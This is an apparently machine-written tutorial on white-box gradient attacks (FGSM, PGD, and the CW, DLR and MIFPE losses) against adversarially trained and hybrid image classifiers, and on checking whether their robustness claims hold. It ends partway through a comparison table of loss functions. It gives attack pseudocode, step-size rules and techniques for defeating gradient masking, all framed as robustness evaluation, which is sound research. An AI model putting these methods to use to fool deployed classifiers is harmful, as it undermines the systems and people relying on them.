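# White-box gradient attacks on adversarially trained and hybrid classifiers, and how to test whether robustness is real

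## Adversarial examples and what the attacker is allowed to do

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Early work was on spam filters. In 2004, researchers got spam past simple linear filters by editing the messages (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*). Interest grew sharply after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that deep image classifiers fail on photographs with changes that people can hardly see. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples", a term still in use.

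Many defences followed, and most failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of this to poor testing. Researchers published defences after incorrect or incomplete evaluations, and others soon broke them. A high robustness score can mean either that there were no adversarial examples to find or that the attack missed them.

### From pixels to a gradient

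CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. The network turns that list into ten scores, called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax formula converts the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the classifier is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. It is close to zero when the network gives the correct class nearly all the probability, and about 4.6 when it gives that class one per cent.

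Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, $\theta$. To determine which way to move each weight, the training program computes a gradient, a list of slopes giving how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute how fast the loss changes as each of the 3,072 input values changes. This is the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. The attacker uses it to decide whether to make each colour value in the picture slightly brighter or slightly darker to raise the loss.

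*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why slight changes to an input can matter, using only a linear score, $w^\top x$. If an attacker changes every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. The effect grows with $n$, even though the change to each value stays tiny. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and changes of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score moves by nearly 1. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical movement would be about 55 times smaller (the square root of 3,072).

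The same contrast between adversarial changes and random noise appears in real networks, which are not linear. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST's handwritten digits that people could barely read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. They describe adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits, so random noise is a weak test of robustness and attackers follow gradients instead.

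### How big is a small change?

Write the change as $\delta$, so that the altered image is $x + \delta$. Researchers measure its size with a norm, and two norms cover most of the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, so it adds up changes across the whole image. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest norm the perturbation may have.

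For CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs usually divide by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 means eight steps up or down. A red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, but a value of 3 may go no lower than 0 because the result must still be a valid image. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in the image at once.

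*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark that ranks defended classifiers, sets the budgets at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different changes to an image. Moving every colour value by the full 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget lets the attacker shift a single colour value by 127 steps of 1/255 and leave the rest unchanged, or shift all of them by about 2.3 steps. A classifier can resist one kind of change and fail against the other, so a robustness figure can't be interpreted without its norm and budget.

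None of these budgets comes from a law of perception. Goodfellow and colleagues began by arguing that, because an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255, a sensible classifier should not react to smaller changes. A budget of 8/255 is well above that limit, so it relies on a different assumption, that no change within the allowed region alters the picture's true label.

### Robust accuracy is a worst case

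Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy asks for more: an image counts only if the classifier is right on every permitted version of it. With $\Delta$ for the set of allowed changes and $f_c$ for the logit of class $c$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i + \delta) = y_i\Big]$$

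The bracket is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so an image contributes 0 if any $\delta$ in the region causes a wrong prediction.

It is impossible to check every image the attacker is allowed to use, because up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values give about $10^{3780}$ different images around one photograph. There is no known shortcut either. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice rules out an exact answer for large models. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

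An evaluator runs an attack, which proposes one $\hat\delta_i$ for each image, and counts how many images the classifier still gets right. This count is an upper bound on the true number. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 clean images right and an attack makes it misclassify 40 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 50%. If a second attack breaks 15 more, it falls to 35%. The true robust accuracy on these images could be anywhere from zero to 35%, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Mathematical guarantees give a lower bound, though often a very loose one.

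Different attacks can give very different robustness figures for the same model. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier that takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and pools predictions from several of its own layers. AutoAttack, a widely used package of four standard attacks, left it with 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Attacks fitted to this defence left about 11%. Both figures come from the same kind of test, on 100 images, so each is uncertain by a few points. Both are valid upper bounds on the model's robust accuracy, but the lower one is tighter, so it is the only one worth quoting.

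An attack can underestimate robust accuracy only if some $\hat\delta_i$ lies outside $\Delta$, in which case the bound no longer holds. The first version of that evaluation had a bug that let changes grow to ten times the permitted size, so the numbers had to be withdrawn and the attack run again.

### Writing a threat model

$\Delta$ is part of a larger statement, the threat model, which fixes what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence itself, because without it nobody could say what would count as refuting the claim. For a CIFAR-10 defence with some randomness in it, an adequate one might read:

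The attacker tries to make the classifier give any wrong label. They may change each colour value by at most 8/255, and the result must be a valid image. They have the architecture, the weights, the source code and every preprocessing step. They also know the distribution from which the defence draws its random numbers, but not the draws for a particular prediction. Our tests used up to 10,000 gradient computations per image.

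An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker, such as "dog" for an image of a cat. Untargeted attacks are easier because every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so resistance to targeted attacks alone is a weaker claim. Sometimes the application determines which errors matter. The maker of a malware detector cares about malicious programs classified as harmless and may not care about harmless programs classified as malicious.

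The norm and budget apply to both the attacker and the defender. If a defender claims resistance to L2 changes up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds with some other kind of change reveals something useful about the system, but Carlini and colleagues would not call it a break, because the defender never claimed resistance to that kind of change.

A defence that draws fresh noise for each prediction can legitimately hide those draws from the attacker, much as a cipher hides its key, while the method stays public. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for any such secret: the defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to work it out. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, since an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A random classifier may also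 get the same image right on one run and wrong on the next, so the evaluator has to define "correct", for instance by averaging over repeated runs.

The literature disagrees about how much compute to allow the attacker. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) limited their claim to attackers who use gradients. They compared this with cryptography, where designers assume an adversary can only do a feasible amount of computation. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends whatever time the best attack needs. The comparison with cryptography is weaker than it sounds, as Mądry and colleagues partly concede, because machine learning has no comparable theory of which problems are hard. It is safer to report the compute used and treat it as a limit of the test, since an attacker with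 more compute may still succeed.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker has white-box access if they have the model's weights, know the defence and can compute gradients through the whole system. Weaker access is black-box, though an attacker who knows, for example, the architecture but not the weights falls somewhere in between.

With score access, the attacker submits images and gets back probabilities or logits. The attacker can't read the gradient directly but can estimate it by nudging the image in many random directions, recording how the score changes each time, and combining the results. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes how the attacker can then take the same projected steps as a white-box attacker, using the estimate in place of the real gradient.

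An attacker with label access sees only the predicted class. Small changes to the image usually leave that class the same, so the attacker starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves along the boundary between classes towards the original image. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts the number of queries needed at up to tens of thousands, while NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its catalogue of attacks that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

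A transfer attacker may send the target no queries. This attacker builds or downloads a substitute model, uses full white-box access to make adversarial examples on it, and tries them on the target. They often work, but success isn't guaranteed, a weakness that *Contract And Conquer* (2026) attributes to known black-box attacks in general. Success depends heavily on the substitute. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used transfer attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, with a generous budget of 16/255. The targets kept 48% accuracy on examples made on ordinary networks but only 13% on examples made on other adversarially trained networks, so an evaluator who tried only ordinary substitutes would have reported more than three times the accuracy that remained under the stronger attack.

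A white-box attacker can also use any attack that requires less access to the model. Resistance to the best white-box attack therefore implies resistance to the others, but the reverse does not hold. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against transfer attacks but 46% against white-box ones. NIST's reason for testing under such strong assumptions is that they show how a system performs against the worst adversary, whether or not that adversary is likely.

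Hiding the defence therefore earns no credit. Security engineers have worked on this basis since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. A defence algorithm is a poor key because its owner cannot replace it quickly, it leaks through staff and published papers, and transfer attacks may succeed without it. A score that depends on the attacker's ignorance would also change once someone disclosed the defence, even if the model stayed the same. Nicholas Carlini, the first author of the 2019 guidelines, had earlier tested defences with David Wagner against attackers unaware that any defence existed, solely to show that some failed even then. Both later regretted not stating that purpose explicitly, and they discouraged other researchers from citing the work to support such a weak threat model.

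### Whether anyone attacks like this

Real attackers seldom behave like the one in the specimen above. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a product or service whose attacker would need a change nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because the viewers are complicit and will tolerate it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. They also argue that the norms are poor measures of what people see, because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but, for most images, is a large change under any of these norms.

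Later real-world evidence mostly supports them. NIST cites a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by optimisation. In network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade detection.

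Ian Goodfellow co-authored both this objection and, a year later, the best-known reply. In that reply, Carlini and colleagues grant that small-norm robustness does not make a system safe against realistic attackers, but argue that a system without it is almost certainly unsafe, since an attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones. The small-norm rules are also exact, so two defences can be tested in the same way and a third party can check the result. In *Position*, a critique of how the field has moved on to language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness within the small-norm ball a necessary but not sufficient condition, and say that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

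The reply is strongest for images, where an attacker may be able to set pixel values directly, so an image classifier should at least pass the test. The reply is weaker for data such as network traffic, where the features depend on one another and many small changes would produce traffic that no one could actually send.

### Adversarial training and hybrid classifiers

The most durable defence uses the attack as a teacher. In adversarial training, the training program attacks the current network at each step and trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a single problem with two halves pulling against each other:

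$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. Training handles the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If anyone could solve the inner problem exactly and bring the resulting loss close to zero, no allowed change would fool the network on the data in question. In practice, training approximates the inner maximum with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). The same researchers admit that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst case, so an adversarially trained network needs testing as much as any other.

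Some designers combine such a network, or a quite different safeguard, with other components, and "hybrid" is the usual label for the result. The word is a loose one. Researchers also apply it to networks that mix two styles of layer, and Croce and colleagues use it for a combination of two attacks. Here a hybrid classifier is one whose decision combines parts of different kinds, and four designs matter:

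- A mixture of a robust and a standard network averages or otherwise blends their outputs, in the hope of keeping the robustness of one and the higher clean accuracy of the other.
- A classifier with extra output classes has more outputs than there are real labels, and the spare ones are meant to absorb adversarial inputs. The threat model must then say whether landing in a spare class counts as an error, a refusal or a correct answer.
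- A joint generative and discriminative model uses one network both to classify images and to judge how plausible an image is in the first place.
- A purifier is a generative model placed in front of a classifier to clean each image before the classifier sees it. NIST mentions a version built on a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise.

For all four, white-box access means access to the whole system, including the blending rule, the spare classes and the purifier. Gradients through the whole system can be hard to compute or can mislead the attack. The original rules of RobustBench excluded classifiers with random steps, an optimisation loop at prediction time, or zero gradients, because no standard attack was reliable against them. A purifier that adds fresh noise to every image falls under that exclusion, so its designers have to build their own attack.

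## Running a PGD attack step by step

### From one step to many

PGD grew out of a one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs a single gradient:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so nearly every colour value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, no attack within the same L∞ budget can do better than FGSM, because each input value affects the score separately and FGSM moves each one as far as the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of the digits altered by FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

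A deep network is not linear, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the allowed region. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) therefore used what they called the basic iterative method, which takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping the result back into the allowed region. For a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, they took ten steps of one unit each. On an ImageNet classifier, FGSM roughly halved accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, but accuracy hardly fell further until the budget reached 32. The iterative attack was more effective than FGSM at all budgets below 48.

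Mądry and colleagues kept this loop but started it from a random point in the allowed region, and people now call this version PGD. (The word "descent" follows a convention in optimisation, since climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) The two methods are otherwise nearly identical, so Carlini and colleagues see little use in running both.

### The loop

For one image and an L∞ budget, the whole attack fits in a few lines:

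```
for each restart:
    z = x + random noise between -eps and +eps in every value
    z = clip(z, 0, 1)
    for each step:
        if the classifier gets z wrong: keep z and stop
        g = gradient of the loss at z
        z = z + alpha * sign(g)
        z = clip(z, x - eps, x + eps)
        z = clip(z, 0, 1)
    if the classifier gets z wrong: keep z and stop
```

Here `alpha` is the step size, and `clip` moves any value outside the two limits to the nearer limit. Clipping to within `eps` of the original is the "projection" in the attack's name, because it replaces `z` with the closest point in the allowed region. Clipping to between 0 and 1 keeps the result a valid image.

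An L2 budget needs a different step and a different projection:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \qquad\qquad z \leftarrow x + (z - x)\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|z - x\|_2}\Big)$$

Dividing the gradient by its length makes every step $\alpha$ long. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls a one-step attack of this kind "Fast Gradient L2". The projection shortens a perturbation that exceeds the budget and keeps its direction. The loop still clips values to the range 0 to 1 afterwards, which can't push the perturbation over the budget because clipping only moves values back towards the original image.

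Both kinds of step discard the size of the gradient because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct class. When that class has a probability of 0.9999, the gradient is about ten thousand times smaller than at a probability near zero, other things being equal, so a step proportional to it would hardly move the image. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) re-ran an evaluation that had made this mistake. The defence's robust accuracy fell from 77% under 50 steps without normalisation to 1% under 100 steps with it. Nearly all the best-performing attacks in *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient attacks and their implementations, also set the step size independently of the gradient's size.

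The loop above stops at the first misclassified image, which is enough to compute robust accuracy. Some programs instead run every step and keep the best point they visited. They should prefer any misclassified point and use the loss only to choose among those, because cross-entropy can be higher at a correctly classified point than at a misclassified one. For example, the loss is 1.02 at a point where the correct class has probability 0.36 and two wrong classes have 0.34 and 0.30, so the classifier is right. It is only 0.80 at a point where the correct class has 0.45 and a wrong class has 0.55. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a loss equal to the largest wrong-class probability minus the correct one. This loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so a program using it can safely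 keep the point with the highest loss.

### A worked example

This example uses a classifier with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, that predicts "yes" when the score $s = 3a - 2b - 0.45$ is above zero. The input is (0.50, 0.40), the correct answer is "yes", and the score is 0.25. The L∞ budget is 0.10, so $a$ can range from 0.40 to 0.60 and $b$ from 0.30 to 0.50. The step size is 0.04. To keep the numbers simple, the attack starts from the input itself.

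For two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, which rises as the score $s$ falls. The score increases with $a$ and decreases with $b$, so every signed step lowers $a$ by 0.04 and raises $b$ by 0.04.

| Step | a | b | Score | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.576 | yes |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.668 | yes |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.48 | −0.15 | 0.771 | no |
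| 3, before clipping | 0.38 | 0.52 | −0.35 | – | – |
| 3, after clipping | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.826 | no |

A full step lowers the score by 0.04 × (3 + 2) = 0.20. The third step overshoots the budget, and the projection moves the input back to the corner of the allowed square, where further steps change nothing. No attack can lower the score by more than $5\varepsilon$, so the prediction flips once the budget exceeds 0.25 / 5 = 0.05. Below that, the classifier is provably robust on this input. Under an L2 budget, the largest possible drop is $\sqrt{13}\,\varepsilon$, so the threshold is about 0.069.

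FGSM reaches (0.40, 0.50) in one step, so PGD's extra steps don't help on a linear classifier. A random start can even slow the attack down. If PGD starts at (0.60, 0.30), the score is 0.75 at first, still 0.15 after three steps, and −0.05 after the fourth. An evaluator who stopped after three steps would count the input as robust, although FGSM finds an adversarial example for it.

### Do different starts reach the same loss?

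The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, so the point PGD reaches depends on where it starts. To measure how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. For a given image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

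The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, at angles close to 90° to one another. On the straight line between two of them, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. This suggests that the loss has many separate peaks of similar height.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find a much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should also resist every "first-order" attack, their term for attacks that use gradients but not, for example, curvature.

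The experiments make this plausible for the networks they tried, but don't prove it. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated, much higher maxima could exist where gradient methods rarely find them. Their evidence comes from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and a defence with extra components may have a very different loss surface. Maxima with similar losses can also give different predictions. If an image is near the boundary between two classes, one maximum may leave it just on the correct side while a slightly higher one pushes it across. On their MNIST network, increasing the number of random starts from one to twenty lowered measured accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

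The conjecture also applies to only one loss at a time. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with extra output classes. Its robust accuracy was 60.64% under PGD, but another gradient attack, with a loss fitted to the defence, reduced it to 35.60% with 100 steps and 26.42% with 1,000. That attack also used only first-order information, so the classifier's resistance to PGD with the standard loss did not extend to all first-order attacks.

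### Steps and step size

The step size $\alpha$ and the number of steps $n$ have to be chosen together. In $n$ signed steps, a colour value can move by at most $n\alpha$. A random start may put it at the wrong edge of its allowed range, and it then has to move $2\varepsilon$ to reach the other edge. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses a common rule, $\alpha = 2.5\,\varepsilon / n$, which allows a total movement of $2.5\,\varepsilon$. This is enough to cross the range and leaves $0.5\,\varepsilon$ for changes of direction. With ten steps and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the rule gives a step size of 2/255.

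Well-known evaluations have fallen short of this. The basic MNIST attack of Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, so a pixel could move by at most 0.4, while crossing the full allowed range can require 0.6. Measured accuracy fell from 93.2% to 91.8% with 100 steps, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Part of that drop may be due to pixels having enough steps to cross the range.

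PGD's steps can be too small to reach the edge of the budget. That seems to be why PGD did worse than FGSM in a case reported in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026). They attacked a small neural network that classifies network traffic, with inputs rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Its accuracy, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30, was 0.713 under FGSM, 0.761 under PGD with ten steps of 0.01, and 0.674 under PGD with ten steps of 0.10. Ten steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.10 (the paper gives 0.30), which is only a third of the way to the edge of the largest budget. The same would happen with images, although Rajhans and Khawarev blame clipping and say the effect is specific to rescaled tabular data. Their proposed step size, $\alpha = \varepsilon/n$, only just reaches the edge, and only if the attack starts from the original input and every step goes the same way.

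**Steps that are too large weaken the attack.** A big step jumps over the maximum, and the next one jumps back. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports results for a ten-step attack with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The attack succeeded 64.8% of the time with steps of 0.01, 57.6% with 0.03 and 40.1% with 0.05. At twice the budget, steps of 0.03 worked best of the three. These were transfer attacks, so the figures would differ in a white-box test.

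Running PGD for too few steps can overstate robustness. Pintor and colleagues re-tested a defence that combines several networks, which its designers had evaluated with ten steps. Robust accuracy fell from 48% at ten steps to zero at 100. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1/255, though one defence needed a million. They also point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

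### Random starts and restarts

Starting away from the original image helps when the gradient at that image doesn't help the attack, which can happen if training has flattened or distorted the loss right around the training images. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying such a start at least once to see whether the result changes, and note that earlier work found ten or more starting points effective.

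Restarts matter most for images on which PGD succeeds only occasionally. If each run independently has a 5% chance of success on an image, ten runs have a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred runs have a 99.4% chance. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* gives a real example from a CIFAR-10 network that was adversarially trained twice.

In that 2019 paper, 100 steps from a single start reduced accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while an outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts reduced it to 52.9%. The outside evaluation used a subset of 1,000 images, so chance may account for a point or two of the difference.

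An image counts as robust only if it survives every run. Averaging the accuracy of separate runs gives a misleadingly high figure. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs each image through two step sizes with five restarts each, adds the one-step perturbation, and keeps the most damaging candidate. In its comparison of 20 networks, one restart and five produced almost identical rankings (a rank correlation above 0.97). A single restart may therefore be enough to compare similar models, but it is a poor measure of how robust any one of them is.

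A PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts computes 2,000 gradients for every image that the classifier still gets right at the end. Images can be dropped as soon as they are misclassified, so testing a weak classifier takes much less compute than testing a strong one.

### Seeing whether the attack has converged

The average loss and the share of images broken so far are worth plotting against the step number. Both should rise and then level off. If either is still climbing at the last step, the attack needs more steps or larger ones. A loss that zigzags usually means the steps are too large.

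Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not change. It is best to hold the step size fixed during this test, because the $2.5\,\varepsilon/n$ rule would halve it when the number of steps doubles, and the test would then change both at once.

To judge the loss curve numerically, Pintor and colleagues track the best loss found so far and calculate what share of its total improvement came in the last ten steps. If the share is 1% or more, they treat the attack as unfinished. For example, if the best loss climbed from 0.2 to 5.2 and gained 0.1 of that in the last ten steps, the share is 2% and the attack should run longer.

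Another plot shows the step at which each image first fails. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) includes this plot for small networks trained on pictures of clothing. The ordinary network mostly failed after the first step, while an adversarially trained network's failures were scattered over the run. A cluster of failures near the end would suggest that the attack stopped too soon. Images that never fail need a separate bar, or they look like late failures.

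Durgule also warns that loss curves can hide large differences in robustness. Two adversarially trained networks ended with average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. However, the losses were measured under attacks with a budget of 0.1, and the accuracies under attacks with a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, which is consistent with the similar losses.

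A flat curve shows that this attack has stopped improving with these settings, but a better attack may still get further. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein compared PGD at several fixed step sizes with a version that adjusts its step size as it runs. The fixed-step runs soon levelled off, while the self-adjusting version kept raising the loss and lowering accuracy.

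### Common coding errors

PGD's signed steps don't converge, so the attack can cross into a wrong class and then leave it. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point even when an earlier one had fooled the classifier. On one defence with a very jagged loss surface, the original attack had found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images.

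The network should be in prediction mode when the attack runs, because some layers behave differently during training. Dropout switches off random units only during training. Batch normalisation rescales its inputs using the current batch during training and stored averages during prediction. If the network is still in training mode, the attack uses gradients of a different function from the one being tested. It may also overwrite the stored averages, which changes the classifier. Clean accuracy should be the same before and after the attack.

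Many networks expect normalised inputs, where each colour value has had a mean subtracted and been divided by a standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If the attack adds its 8/255 after normalisation, the image changes by only about 2/255, a quarter of the budget. If the code omits normalisation altogether, clean accuracy usually drops, which reveals the mistake. The simplest fix is to make normalisation part of the model, as *The Shape of Events* does, so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values and the gradient passes through the normalisation step.

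Using a published library does not rule out such errors. *AttackBench* scores each attack by how closely it matches the best result from any tested attack. On CIFAR-10 with an L1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes, the same attack scored 90.9% in one implementation and 26% in another. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which discusses the same benchmark, also lists crashes and mix-ups in label numbering. A separate script is worth writing to reload each adversarial image, measure its distance from the original and classify it again.

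## Choosing stronger attacks than plain PGD

Plain PGD can fail because of its loss function or its fixed step size. Stronger attacks change both, and changing the loss usually helps more.

### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

The gradient of the loss reaches the image through the logits. For cross-entropy, the slopes with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

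An attack step pushes the correct logit down with strength $1 - p_y$ and each wrong logit up with strength $p_i$. Both strengths shrink as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct class. Signed steps compensate for a small gradient unless it underflows to zero.

Most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, which has a precision of $2^{-23}$ near 1. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use this figure in their error analysis in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. If the correct logit leads the next one by $\Delta$ and all the others are far behind, then $p_y = 1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$. The sum $1 + e^{-\Delta}$ rounds to exactly 1 once $e^{-\Delta}$ falls below half that precision, or $2^{-24}$, which happens when $\Delta$ exceeds $24 \ln 2 \approx 16.6$.

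When the correct logit leads by about 17 or more, the computed probability of the correct class is 1, the loss is 0, and the gradient with respect to the correct logit is 0. Part of the gradient remains because the wrong classes still have tiny non-zero probabilities. At a lead of about 103, $e^{-\Delta}$ becomes too small for a 32-bit number, according to Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*. The whole gradient is then zero and PGD stops moving.

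A classifier can have leads this large without being more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 10 turns an ordinary lead of 4 into a lead of 40, but it changes no predictions because the order of the logits stays the same.

Yu and Xu tested Neural Level Sets, a CIFAR-10 network whose top logit can exceed the others by thousands. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy lowered that only to 79.12%. The same attack with rescaled logits lowered it to 40.06%. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein attacked the same network and found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made PGD effective again.

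### Losses that avoid the problem

The simplest remedy is to drop the exponentials. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss (CW) compares the strongest wrong logit with the correct one:

$$L_{\text{CW}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin loss, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant scales the loss, but signed steps use only the sign of the gradient, so only an extreme factor could cause trouble.

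Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio loss (DLR) removes the dependence on scale altogether. It divides the CW loss by the distance between the highest and third-highest logits. With $z_{(1)} \geq z_{(2)} \geq \dots$ for the logits in descending order,

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{L_{\text{CW}}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Any constant factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. When the classifier is correct, the loss lies between −1 and 0. The loss needs at least three classes, so it does not work for a binary classifier.

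Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy and rescaled its input instead. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), is

$$L_{\text{MIFPE}} = \text{CE}\!\left(\frac{T\,z}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}},\; y\right) \qquad T = 1$$

The program treats the denominator as a constant when it computes the gradient. The division resets the lead to 1 at every step, well away from both limits.

The following table gives each loss for a three-class classifier with logits (6, 2, 1), where the first class is correct, and again with those logits multiplied by 10. The last row is the probability-margin loss from the previous section, which is the largest wrong-class probability minus the correct-class probability.

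| Loss | Logits (6, 2, 1) | Logits (60, 20, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.025 | 0 after rounding |
| CW | −4 | −40 |
| DLR | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| MIFPE | 0.50 | 0.50 |
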